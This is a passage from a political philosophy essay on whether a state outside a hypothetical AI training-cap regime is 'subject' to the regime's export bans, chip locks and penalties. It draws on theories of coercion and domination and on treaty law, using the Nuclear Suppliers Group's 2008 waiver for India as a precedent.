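Her account makes the question of coercion depend on a prior question about rights. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) had objected to accounts of this type. Socialists and defenders of the market had long disagreed about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. On a rights-based account, they would have to settle whether capitalism is just before they could tell whether a wage offer is coercive, and by then the answer would no longer interest anyone. Similarly, the members and the outside state would have to agree on whether training above the cap wrongs anybody before they could settle the question of coercion, and that is probably what they disagree about.

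Bloks accepts that the demos depends on a theory of rights, and her account gives a definite result for the cap. She distinguishes duties that people have before any institutions exist, such as the duty not to kill, from duties that need institutions to make them precise. She thinks only rules that enforce the second kind need democratic justification. A duty not to put other countries in grave danger could well belong to the first kind, but it doesn't set the limit at what 100,000 chips can do in 30 days. Someone has to choose that number, and the outside state can ask why it had no part in the choice.

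### Refusing to sell

Unlike a border guard, a chip-maker that turns down an order uses no force and only withholds something. Jane does the same when she declines to come to the Thai restaurant, and Abizadeh and Miller agree that she coerces nobody. But people sometimes withhold things to control others. To tell when this amounts to coercion, philosophers ask whether someone has made a threat or an offer. Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make a person worse off if she does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she does.

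Both definitions leave open what her situation should be compared with to decide whether she would be worse or better off. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set off most of the modern discussion, called this point of comparison the baseline. In his best-known example, a slave-owner who beats his slave every morning says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, because the slave would be better off, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat. Nozick's other example, which Zimmerman discusses, is an addict whose supplier usually charges 20 dollars a dose and now demands an unpleasant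 favour as well. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to getting no drug, so the normal baseline applies and the proposal is again a threat.

Now suppose the members tell the outside state that their firms may sell it the other 90,000 chips if it promises to keep to the cap. The members will call this an offer. While the ban lasts, the state can buy only the small manufacturer's 10,000 chips. Whether that makes it worse off depends on the baseline.

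| Baseline | Chips the state would have | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it would have had without the regime | 100,000 | Worse off by 90,000 |
| What it is entitled to, if nobody owes it chips | 10,000 | No worse off |
| What it is entitled to, if it may buy from any willing seller | 100,000 | Worse off by 90,000 |
| What it had before, if the members' firms had never supplied it | 10,000 | No worse off |
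| What it had before, if they had always filled orders of this size | 100,000 | Worse off by 90,000 |

The first baseline removes the members' rules and keeps everything else. Zimmerman uses a similar comparison for the highwayman, whose victim would have kept both his money and his life if the highwayman had never made his proposal. But nearly every harmful decision leaves someone worse off than he would have been without it, so this baseline brings the coercion view close to the all-affected principle. The difference is in the purpose, since the members hold back chips in order to limit what others can train, whereas American factories do not produce acid rain in order to change what Canadians do.

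On the second baseline, the argument is about rights. The outside state has no right to make a foreign company sell to it, but it may have a right to deal with willing sellers without interference from others. The members would answer that every government decides what its own firms may export. The two sides would then be having the sort of moral dispute that Zimmerman wanted to keep out of the definition.

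The third baseline is based on past trade. Harry Frankfurt, another critic of Nozick, pointed out that a shopkeeper who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were, but this is not a threat if they can shop elsewhere. So cutting off supply is not a threat merely because the members' firms used to supply the state. But Zimmerman repeats an example from Daniel Lyons about a donor who has given a college money for years and says he will stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman thinks this is a coercive threat, even though the donor never owed the college anything and his cause may be good. This seems right, because the donor is using the college's reliance on him to get his way. The members are in much the same position if they let the state build its programme on their chips and then cut off the supply to make it accept the cap.

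Alan Wertheimer favours a moral baseline but allows that several are useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thinks the choice depends on what is at issue in a particular claim. The outside state wants a say because other governments have decided something that it would otherwise have decided for itself. It is not asking to be excused for a wrong or released from a contract. The natural comparison is therefore with what would have happened if those governments had not made the decision, which favours the first baseline. The members can still invoke the second, but they would then be arguing that they had a right to pressure the state, not that they had not pressured it.

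The first baseline also shows why banning willing sellers differs from one seller's refusal. Suppose that three firms in the member states would each sell the outside state 30,000 chips. If one of them turns the order down, it withholds only its own goods. The state still gets 70,000 chips, counting the small manufacturer's, and reaches the cap in about 43 days. If the members' governments ban the sales, the state gets only the small manufacturer's 10,000, however eager the three firms are to sell. The governments have blocked sales of other people's goods that the buyer and sellers would otherwise have agreed to.

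Zimmerman and Miglino each suggest a reason why this might count as coercion. Zimmerman, as Kiener reports him, holds that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being better off. His example is an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while keeping her from finding work elsewhere. The members would be doing something similar if they blocked the sales and then offered chips in return for a promise. Miglino imagines that he wants an Aston Martin. He thinks his autonomy is invaded if another agent has decided that he is not to have one, but not if he can't afford one or the company has withdrawn the car from the market. By this test the ban invades the outside state's autonomy, because the members have decided that it is not to have the chips. But the test may be too broad. A dealer who dislikes Miglino and won't sell him the car has also decided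 that he is not to have it, at least not from that dealer, and this looks no worse than what Jane does to Peter.

The distinction between a ban and a refusal also depends on who owns the firms. If the members bought all three chip-makers and then declined to sell, there would be no willing sellers left to ban, but the outside state would still have the same 10,000 chips and the same 300 days. On Joel Feinberg's account, which Kiener also describes, buying the firms would not by itself clear the members of coercion, because an offer can be coercive even if the person making it didn't cause the other's difficulties. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. But Feinberg does require that refusing would have an unacceptable consequence, and a slower AI programme is much less serious than the death of a child.

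### The four measures

All these accounts were written for people, and a state has no body to restrain. Independence is perhaps the part of Raz's account that applies best to states, since a state can be subject to another's will much as a person can. Those who doubt this can treat a threat to the state as a threat to its residents, who would suffer most of the harm.

Measure (d) is the clearest case. The members tell the outside state what they will do if it trains above the cap, they mean this to deter it, and it believes them. If the penalty is a naval blockade, they are threatening physical force and meet all of Abizadeh's conditions. Miller might call even this prevention, because the state could still train anything smaller, but the murderous version of Jane is a good reason not to follow him. A tariff is more difficult, since it would have to qualify by leaving the state with too few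 options or by destroying one that its plans depend on. Zimmerman has a test for how serious a threat must be. Let A be keeping to the cap, T the penalty and u the value that the state places on an outcome. The members coerce it into keeping to the cap only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

where n is a threshold above zero. In words, giving in has to be considerably better for the state than defying the members and paying the penalty. A robber who says "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" doesn't come close. Neither do the members if they threaten a two per cent tariff and the state would rather pay it than give up its model. Zimmerman admits that he doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies, and somewhere between the tariff and the blockade there will be penalties about which nobody can be sure.

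On Bloks's account, (d) could count as a warning, but only if the state had a prior duty not to train above the cap, the members had standing to enforce that duty, and the penalty was proportionate. A blockade in response to a training run that endangered nobody would fail at least the first and third conditions.

Under (b), the members coerce resellers. Abizadeh mentions a close parallel, the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, by which the United States threatens foreign companies that trade with Cuba. He thinks such laws must be justified to outsiders to be legitimate, because they address outsiders directly. But a trading company with no assets in the member states, whose managers never travel there, may not meet his fourth condition, because it may not believe that the members can punish it. It would then have a duty under their law without being subject to a coercive threat. Abizadeh would, however,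 count a bakery that exports to the members and has never owned a chip as subject to coercion, because it could lose something if it ever broke the rule. He would give it very little say. The members do not threaten the outside state, which is the buyer, and affect it only by threatening resellers.

The same is true of (a). The people the members threaten are the managers of their own chip-makers, who can usually vote where they live. The outside state could ignore Abizadeh's conditions for threats and say that the members have simply taken an option away. But they have used no force on the state, and Miller would add that it is free to buy elsewhere and to train smaller models. Its case is therefore weak if the right baseline is what it is entitled to and nobody owes it a chance to buy chips. Its case is stronger if the baseline is a world without the regime, or if the members use the ban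 to extract a promise. Even then, 10,000 chips may leave a small country with an adequate range of options but a large country with hostile neighbours with a range that is far too narrow.

Measure (c) involves no threat, since the chip stops working whatever anyone intends, so if it coerces, it does so as an act. For Abizadeh, an act is coercive only if its normal effect is to remove in advance an option that a person would otherwise have had, and a lock is designed to do this. He treats physical force against someone's body, or barriers to her movement, as sufficient. A disabled chip is neither, but he leaves open that other ways of removing an option may count. Most philosophers since Nozick have said little about such devices because, as Anderson (2010) observes in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, they identify coercion with using threats to pressure someone's will. Anderson's alternative,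 as Kiener summarises it, is that one party coerces another by using a large difference in power to constrain what the other can do, which describes the lock well.

The baseline then matters in the same way as with (a), except that the state may own the chips. A buyer who knew about the lock when he paid for the chip got what he bought and is no worse off than he had reason to expect. If the members installed the lock later through a software update, they made a working chip useless. The buyer is then worse off on all three baselines, because he was entitled to a working chip, had one before, and would still have one without the regime.

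## Subjection as living under power that others control

A supplier who could cut off a customer but hasn't places no duty on him and makes no threat, yet the customer may still run his business in a way that keeps the supplier happy. States can be in the same position. Suppose the members have passed an export law but have so far licensed every sale to the outside state, which expects to receive all 100,000 of the chips it wants. The members can cancel the licences at any time. The outside state has no duty under this law and nobody has threatened it. It is therefore not subject to the members' decisions on the duty view or the coercion view, but it is already subject to them on the two broadest readings of "subject".

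### Ground rules without membership

The name "all-subjected principle" comes from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who found the idea in work by Joshua Cohen, Charles Sabel and Rainer Forst. Her essay *Abnormal Justice*, which also appears in her book *Scales of Justice*, starts from disputes in which people cannot agree on whose interests count. In one, unions in rich countries try to keep out imports made under low safety standards. Workers' organisations in poorer countries reply that they cannot yet meet the standards the unions demand, and call the policy unjust protectionism. An import ban would bind only importers in the rich countries, but workers abroad would lose their market. Those workers would be in much the same position as the outside state under (a), which loses its suppliers through a law that binds only the suppliers.

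Fraser argues that people count if they are subject to a governance structure that "sets the ground rules that govern their interaction". The structure need not be a state. Her examples include the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency. On her view, a person can be subject to such a body without being a citizen or any other kind of member of it. She even includes people in sub-Saharan Africa who take little part in world trade because, as she sees it, the rules of the global economy have disconnected them from that economy against their will.

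By itself, this principle entitles people to equal consideration but not to a say in decisions. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, illustrates the difference with an example from Robert Nozick. Someone choosing whom to marry should consider the feelings of the suitors she turns down, but they get no part in the decision. Fraser bases the right to a say on a further principle, parity of participation, which requires arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. Poverty, low status and decision rules that deny some people an equal voice can all prevent this. She wants new global institutions to settle disputes about who counts, but leaves their design open.

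The members' export law fits Fraser's account whether they grant licences or refuse them, because it determines who may buy advanced chips and on what conditions. A buyer who gets a licence is still subject to it. However, the law may not be important enough to count. Fraser has in mind rules that structure large parts of social life, and rules on the chip trade would qualify only if much of a country's economy or security came to depend on that trade. Until the members pass an export law, the outside state is subject only to the general rules of trade.

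### The supplier who has not refused

Republican philosophers think that being free means not having a master. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) did much to revive this idea. Pettit holds that A dominates B if A can interfere arbitrarily in choices that B is in a position to make. In later work he puts less weight on the word "arbitrary" and asks whether B controls A's power to interfere. A kindly master who leaves his slave alone still dominates him, because the slave depends on the master staying kind. Flattering the master, or learning to want only what he will allow, does not make the slave free.

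Pettit allows that omissions can count as interference, even though a refusal to sell seems to leave the buyer where he was. His example is a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. Few countries need advanced chips that urgently, so a republican has to show that the outside state depends on them for something important, much as Fraser has to show that the export law matters enough.

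Pettit extends his ideal to relations between states, which can be dominated by other states, multinational companies and international bodies. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he suggests that peoples are free in their dealings with one another if they can speak frankly, without fear or deference. The outside state would fail this test if it dropped its objection to a fishing treaty because its chip licences were up for renewal, even if nobody on the other side had mentioned chips. Pettit values the freedom of states for the sake of the people who live in them. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni do too in *What Is a Free State?* (2016), where they ask what such freedom requires in a globalised economy. A dictatorship that complained about the members' power over its chips would be asking for a protection it denies its own citizens.

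Pettit also holds that only an agent can dominate, and that a group acting together can be an agent but a mere network cannot. Suppose only three firms, each in a different country, are willing to sell chips to the outside state. If the governments do not coordinate and one of them bans exports, the state can still buy from the other two firms. Once the three governments can act as one, they can block sales from all three. So on the republican view, forming the AI regime gives its members a new power over the outside state before they have decided anything about it.

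Republicans value democracy partly as a way to control power of this kind. A government constantly interferes with its citizens, but Pettit thinks it does not dominate them if they share equally in controlling what it does. Miller similarly argues that a vote protects people from domination. But other things protect people too. If the outside state mined a mineral that the members' chip-makers depended on, the members would hesitate to cut it off. The members could also commit themselves to fixed criteria for licences and let an independent tribunal overrule their refusals. Either would reduce their power over the outside state without giving it any part in their decisions.

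Fraser and Pettit therefore disagree about several situations.

| Situation | Subject on Fraser's account? | Dominated on Pettit's account? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no export law, and the three governments do not coordinate | No | Hardly at all |
| The governments have formed a regime but have no export law yet | No | Yes |
| The members license every sale and can cancel at will | Yes | Yes |
| The members follow fixed criteria, and a tribunal can overrule them | Yes | Much less |

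### Does subjection collapse into being affected?

Defenders of the all-subjected principle promised that it would include far fewer people than the all-affected principle. Requiring a legal duty helped limit the number, but Fraser and the republicans both drop that requirement. The outside state has no duties under the members' export law, only fewer or less secure options. If that counts as subjection, exposure to acid rain would seem to count too, and the all-subjected principle would then be the same as the all-affected principle.

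Goodin and Arrhenius come close to this conclusion by a different route. In their paper in Bowman's collection, they point out that governments make many grave decisions without passing a law, such as going to war, leaving a treaty or closing a border. People ought to have democratic control over these decisions for the same reason they ought to control legislation. But since a war is not something one obeys, people are subject to it only in another sense that the Oxford English Dictionary records, being exposed to something harmful. This sounds much more like being affected than being bound, which is one reason Goodin and Arrhenius treat the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle.

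Goodin and Arrhenius argue that a decision affects everyone who is subject to it, but the people subject to it could still be far fewer than the people it affects. The collapse objection also needs the converse, that everyone a decision affects is subject to it. The converse is false if a country's safety laws affect foreign customers, who pay higher prices, but do not subject them to anything. Goodin and Arrhenius themselves mention that a firm supporter of the all-subjected principle might regard subjection as the only way of being affected that morally matters.

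Even the weaker claim needs some defence. A lifelong teetotaller is subject to a ban on alcohol but loses nothing by it, so he belongs in A only if having a duty counts as being affected. This is a reasonable view, but it makes the subset claim true largely by definition.

The all-subjected and all-affected principles might rest on different reasons even where they pick out the same people. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) argues that the ideal of self-determination supports rights of individual and collective autonomy rather than the all-affected principle. This could help a defender of the all-subjected principle keep the two apart. It helps a state outside the agreement less, because the member states are also self-governing peoples and can claim the same autonomy over what their firms export.

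Fraser once favoured the all-affected principle. She gave it up partly because of what she calls the butterfly effect, the idea that everything affects everyone, which would make the principle include all of humanity in every decision. She also objects that it leaves social scientists to decide who counts by tracing causes. Subjection to a governance structure is supposed to pick out a relationship that matters morally, not just a causal one.

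Neither reason is decisive. A defender of the all-affected principle can avoid the butterfly problem by counting only serious effects. Fraser also needs causal claims. She counts the Africans in her example because the rules of the global economy cause their exclusion from it, and someone has to show that they do. An economist who blamed that exclusion on civil war or bad harvests would be disputing whether the Africans were subjects, using the kind of evidence Fraser did not want to rely on.

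### Where a line could run

Fraser can reply that rules of entry govern the people they keep out. A nightclub's door policy applies to everyone in the queue, including those the doorman sends home, and we can see this without studying causes. It doesn't apply to neighbours kept awake by the music. By the same reasoning, an export law on chips governs the outside state, because the law regulates dealings between sellers and buyers and the state is one of the buyers. A labour-safety law regulates dealings between employers and workers, so the foreign customer is more like the neighbour.

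Fraser's distinction between rules and mere effects also helps with a problem for the duty view. A law on water pollution puts duties only on polluters, but it sets the terms on which they may treat the people downstream, so on Fraser's account those people are plausibly subject to it too. But the same could be said of American air-quality laws and the Canadians affected by acid rain. Whether it is true depends on whether sending smoke over a border counts as interaction. If it does, the all-subjected principle includes the people its defenders used to show how it differs from its rival. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how a factory that pollutes a river interacts with the people downstream. Fraser's distinction works best for trade, where each side has to deal with the other, and worst for pollution.

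Counting only intended restrictions as subjection would fit badly with the accounts it is meant to defend, although it would separate the export ban from acid rain. The people who wrote the rules of the global economy need not have aimed to disconnect anyone in Africa, so Fraser's most striking example would no longer count. The republican thinks the members' power matters before they use it, but he could not call it subjection until they intended a restriction. Intentions are also easy to disguise. A member could say it was keeping chips at home because its own hospitals were short of them, and the outside state would be just as far from its 100,000.

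A republican is more likely to ask who controls something that others cannot do without. Acid rain harms Canadians, but American factory owners can't use it to put pressure on Canada when Canada displeases them. The members of an AI agreement can use their control over chips this way, though how much power it gives them depends on the alternatives. If manufacturers outside the regime could supply 60,000 chips, an outside state could reach the cap without the members' help in 50 days instead of 300, and the members' power over it would be modest. This test is probably the best one for the AI case, because it explains why the members' position differs from that of any ordinary seller. But it can make a say in another country's policy depend on geology. If the only deposit of some essential metal lay under Portugal, every country that used the metal would be subject to Portuguese mining policy,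 and most people would think that those countries needed a reliable supply contract more than a vote on that policy.

Perhaps the line does not have to be exact. Arrhenius distinguishes a normative ideal, which states our ultimate aim, from a decision method, which is a practical way of pursuing it. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that does most for people's well-being and still tell everyone to keep promises, because people who try to calculate the consequences each time will often get them wrong. Similarly, someone could accept the all-affected principle as an ideal and use subjection as the working test, because it is easier to find out whose dealings a rule governs than to trace all its effects. The collapse objection would then be much weaker, but so would the claim that subjection matters in its own right.

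### Fairness and autonomy

In a talk reported by the Center for Critical Democracy Studies, Eva Erman, a political theorist at Stockholm University, argued that the two principles are compatible because democracy has several functions and serves several values. She thinks a version of the all-affected principle best serves one of those values, procedural fairness, and she applies it to decision-making generally. She uses a version of the all-subjected principle for another value, political autonomy, but applies it only to coercive decisions.

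Institutions also implement and monitor decisions, as well as make them. Erman's *Democracy and the Boundary Problems of Political Legitimacy* explores the idea that what makes a body legitimate may depend on which of these it does. In an AI regime, one body might set the cap, another issue export licences and a third inspect data centres. An outside state could have a good claim to be heard on the cap but none to help inspect data centres in the member countries.

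On this approach, it no longer matters much if a broad reading of subjection becomes hard to distinguish from affectedness, because people affected by a decision have their own claim, based on fairness. The difficulty is now in deciding what counts as coercive. An outside state affected by an export ban can appeal to fairness, but it also has a claim based on autonomy only if the ban coerces it. Philosophers who disagree about the baseline for judging coercion will also disagree about whether the ban is coercive.

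When Erman writes about AI with her colleague Markus Furendal, they mostly describe people as affected by it. *New research project*, Stockholm University's announcement of their joint work, states that in democratic societies the people AI technology affects should decide together on the goals and means of governing it. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) conclude that because AI affects everyone, its development should arguably be under democratic control. They think that who exactly should have a say depends on why we value democracy.

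Much of this helps the outside state. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, warn that control by a few powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies. A regime whose members make nearly all the world's advanced chips is an obvious candidate for such control. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that good results are not enough without legitimate procedures, so the members could not defend their cap solely on the ground that it keeps everyone safe. They also could not leave the matter to their chip-makers by having them consult foreign customers. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, hold that companies can make governance more transparent and accountable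 but currently lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic.

The same reasoning works against the outside state. If everyone whom AI affects should have a say in governing it, the members' citizens should have a say in whether the outside state trains a model that could endanger them. The outside state cannot claim a voice in the members' export policy because that policy has effects abroad and then treat its own training runs as a domestic matter. Fraser's version favours the outside state, because an export law sets rules for other people's dealings, whereas a training run, however dangerous, sets no rules for anyone. This is not obviously fair to people in the member countries who would bear the risk.

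### From the export ban to the cap

These broad readings give the outside state its first real claim over measure (a), since it had no claim on the duty view and only a weak case for coercion. On Fraser's account, the ban governs the state's dealings with the members' firms by prohibiting them. Her principle is about people, so the claim belongs first to the state's inhabitants, and she would not assume that their government speaks for them. A republican would care more that the members could lift or tighten the ban at will. The members could answer much of that complaint by publishing their criteria and accepting an outside tribunal, even if they still sold the state nothing.

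Measure (b) strengthens both claims. It extends the members' rules to sales that involve none of their firms, and it closes the second-hand market, which had given the outside state some independence from the members. The resellers are also subject to the rule, but the buyer's claim no longer depends on theirs.

The lock in (c) is the hardest case for the duty view, but it is fairly easy for this one. The members require manufacturers to install the lock, which is a rule about who may use advanced chips, and the hardware carries out that rule. How far the lock dominates the outside state depends on its design. If it responds only to location and nobody can alter it afterwards, the members have used their power once. If every chip needs a new authorisation from the members each month, they can stop the state's programme at any time, and they have this power even if they never withhold an authorisation.

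Fraser's account gives a less certain result for (d). A standing schedule of penalties for any state that exceeds the cap would be a set of enforceable rules for how states may develop AI, and the outside state would be subject to it. But a single ultimatum to one state is hardly a governance structure. A republican would say that the members dominate the outside state if they can blockade it without answering to anyone, whether or not they have threatened to. But they may have had that power for decades before they formed the AI regime. A say in setting the cap would then give the outside state some control over one use of the power and leave it exposed to the others.

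## What law binds a state that has not joined a treaty

On the duty view, an outside state has a claim only if it has a legal duty. A state can take on such a duty by accepting it. It can also become bound if the treaty's rule becomes customary law, which applies to states whether or not they signed the treaty, or if the UN Security Council imposes the rule. If none of these happens, the treaty's members can still refuse to trade with the state, as governments have done with nuclear fuel and ozone-depleting chemicals.

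### Articles 34 to 38

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the basic rules. It defines a "third State" as a state that is not a party to the treaty in question. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third State without its consent.

Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates a duty for an outside state only if the parties intend it to and the state expressly accepts the duty in writing. Praise for the training cap in a speech by the state's president would not be enough, nor would years of staying below the cap. Article 36 sets a lower bar for rights. If the members' treaty gave every state a right to see their AI safety research, the outside state would be presumed to agree unless it indicated otherwise. If it used the right, it would have to meet any conditions the treaty attached.

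Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted a duty, the parties cannot change or cancel it without that state's consent, unless otherwise agreed. Suppose an outside state accepts the cap in writing but doesn't join, and the members later halve the cap to what 50,000 chips can do in 30 days. The lower cap does not bind the outside state. That state has no vote in the regime, but it can veto changes to its own duty, which most voters cannot do.

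Article 18 requires a government that has signed the agreement but not yet ratified it not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A training run ten times the size of the cap might well do so. The government can end this duty by making clear that it will not become a party.

Article 34 concerns only the duties and rights a treaty creates for an outside state. It doesn't stop the members from agreeing to sell that state nothing or to put locks in their chips. Measures (a) and (c) are therefore compatible with it, however much they harm the state. Measure (b) relies on the members' national laws, and whether a state may legislate for foreigners is a separate question.

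Neither the United States nor India has ratified the Vienna Convention, so both are third states to it. This makes little practical difference, because international lawyers regard the rule in Article 34 as part of customary law.

### How a treaty rule becomes custom

Customary law consists of general practices that states accept as law, an acceptance lawyers call *opinio juris*. Article 38 of the convention confirms that a treaty rule can bind third states if it becomes custom.

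The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* in 2018. They describe how a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty as custom. The treaty may write down an existing custom, settle the form of an emerging one, or start a practice that later becomes custom. A new AI regime would most likely have to take the third route. The Commission warns against concluding too readily that a treaty has produced custom in this way, and relies on a 1969 International Court of Justice case about the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The Court disagreed. It said that such a rule must be suitable as the basis of a general rule of law, and that state practice must be extensive and virtually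 uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The practice must also show that states think the law requires it.

The training cap would have trouble meeting these conditions. A figure such as 100,000 chips for 30 days looks like a technical setting that the members will keep revising. A general duty not to train models that endanger other countries would have a better chance. The members' own restraint would be weak evidence because, as the Commission points out, it can be attributed to the treaty. The conduct of non-members, and of members towards them, would be stronger evidence.

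The members' chip controls make a customary rule harder to show. If an outside state stays below the cap because it cannot get enough chips, it has not accepted the cap as law. The better the controls work, the less anyone can infer from the restraint of the states they restrict. A state that wants to train large models would also probably count as specially affected, so its refusal would matter more than the agreement of a country with no interest in training them. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that strong adherence to the practice of deterrence was hindering the development of a customary ban on their use.

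The members could not avoid these difficulties by getting the UN General Assembly to declare the cap binding. A resolution can be evidence of custom or encourage states to develop it, but according to the Commission, it cannot create custom by itself.

States sometimes claim rights under custom as well. Portugal claimed a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory between its enclaves, arguing that permission had always been granted. The Court rejected this argument in 1960 because India had been free to refuse. Similarly, an outside state that has received a licence for every chip it ordered could not claim a customary right to the next shipment on that basis alone.

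### Objecting in time

A state can avoid being bound by an emerging custom if it becomes a persistent objector. According to the International Law Commission, it must object while the rule is still forming, state its objection clearly, make it known to other states and keep it up. For example, when the rule allowing a twelve-mile territorial sea was emerging, some states preferred limits of three, four or six miles and did not want others to enforce wider limits against them.

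A state can object in words alone. It need not keep repeating the objection, but it must do so when silence would suggest that it had given in. The exemption lasts only as long as the state maintains its objection, which it must first make before the rule has formed. The Commission leaves open whether objecting helps against peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, to which international law allows no exceptions.

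An outside state should therefore object as soon as other governments start to describe the cap as a rule for everyone. Objecting takes little effort, but it would protect the state only from the legal duty, since a persistent objector can still run out of chips.

Customary law fits the all-subjected principle better than one might expect, because the states it binds help make it through their conduct, even though they don't vote on it. If enough states object, no rule forms, and a single state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can exempt itself, unlike an outvoted citizen. But these protections are less useful to a state that became independent after the rule had formed, or whose foreign ministry was too small to notice it forming.

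### When the Security Council decides

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council order measures once it has found a threat to the peace. A Council decision can therefore give a state duties that it refused to accept in a treaty. Strictly speaking, the state has still consented, because it joined the UN, but it consented to a procedure rather than to any particular rule, and possibly did so in 1945.

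The UN Security Council has mostly used Chapter VII to deal with particular crises, but in *Resolution 1540* (2004) it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in general a threat to international peace and security. The resolution ordered all states not to support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to acquire or use these weapons, as the Council's summary records, and required states to pass and enforce laws against such activities. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution binds every UN member and that this route is quicker than making a treaty. The resolution bound India, Pakistan and Israel, which had all stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it did not require them to join the NPT or give up their own weapons.

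Critics objected that the Council had made itself a legislature by laying down general rules for every country, with no end date. States normally make such rules by treaty, so that each can decide whether to join. The UN had 191 members in 2004 and the Council had fifteen, so 176 states acquired duties from a decision on which they had no vote. The five permanent members spent months on an American draft before they opened the discussion to anyone else, including the Council's ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by a disarmament group. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the resulting text as a code of conduct on which those five could agree.

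India worried that a UN Security Council with legislative powers would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, had argued that a body of fifteen states was not representative enough to legislate. Pakistan still voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously, and its ambassador said that Pakistan shared the central objective, according to the Council's record of the meeting.

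Defenders of the resolution can say that the Charter does not limit the Council to particular crises, and that a treaty would have left gaps wherever a state declined to join. This is a good argument that the duties are legally valid, but a much weaker answer to the all-subjected principle, which is concerned with duties that are valid even though the people bound by them had no part in making them.

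If the Council applied the training cap to every country, the outside state would have a legal duty to comply. On the duty view, that would give it a much stronger claim than any it has under (a) or (c), though the claim would be against the Council rather than the AI regime. Any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution, so it would bind only outside states that none of them protected. A resolution modelled closely on 1540 would cover private firms and other non-state actors, so it might not restrict the outside state's national programme.

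### India and the nuclear suppliers

The NPT allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons, and forbids all its other parties to have them. India considered this discriminatory and never joined. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had no duties under the NPT, so the test did not breach it. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on guidelines for selling nuclear materials and equipment. In 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which meant that a buyer outside the five recognised nuclear powers had to put all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. India could not do this without opening its weapons programme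 to inspectors.

The guidelines are not a treaty. Each government applies them through its own export laws, so the legal duties fell on exporters in the member countries, as under (a). India had no duty to accept inspections, but without them it could not buy most of the reactors, fuel and technology it wanted for its civil power programme. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) called this a "technology denial regime" and spoke of decades of isolation. India objected more to unequal treatment than to nuclear controls themselves. When the group met to consider an exception for India, Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, repeated that India wanted "non-discriminatory" disarmament that would apply to everyone.

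That meeting took place in Vienna in September 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) reports that the participating governments adopted the exception by consensus, working from an American draft. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the deal, the group had 45 members, and the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that spoke against it. India was not a member and had no vote.

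The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) set aside the guideline paragraphs containing the full-scope condition, so the group's members could supply civil facilities in India that were under the Agency's safeguards. The waiver was based on Indian commitments that included continuing its moratorium on nuclear testing, bringing its export control lists into line with the group's and adhering to the group's guidelines. The group's chairman was to consult India, but decisions about carrying out the waiver stayed with the members.

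India therefore got an exemption and some consultation, but no part in the group's decisions. In one respect it was now more exposed to those decisions, because it had promised to follow guidelines that other governments could rewrite. It had not promised this while the guidelines were being used against it. It is doubtful that the promise created a legal duty, since Article 35 is about treaties and the guidelines are not a treaty.

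The group did change its rules in 2011, when it banned the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. The Hindu reported that India's foreign minister told Parliament that the 2008 exemption had involved "reciprocal commitments" and that India expected its partners to honour theirs. Because India had no vote, it could complain only that a bargain had been broken. It applied to join in 2016, but the group decides by consensus, and China's opposition was enough to keep India out.

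Nuke Info Tokyo's *Japanese Groups Protest NSG Exemption for India* opposed the waiver, calling it unacceptable for India to get nuclear trade despite having developed weapons outside the NPT. Countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons could reasonably ask what they had received in return. If an AI regime exempted a large outside state, members that had accepted the cap would likely ask the same question.

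### The ozone treaty and its outsiders

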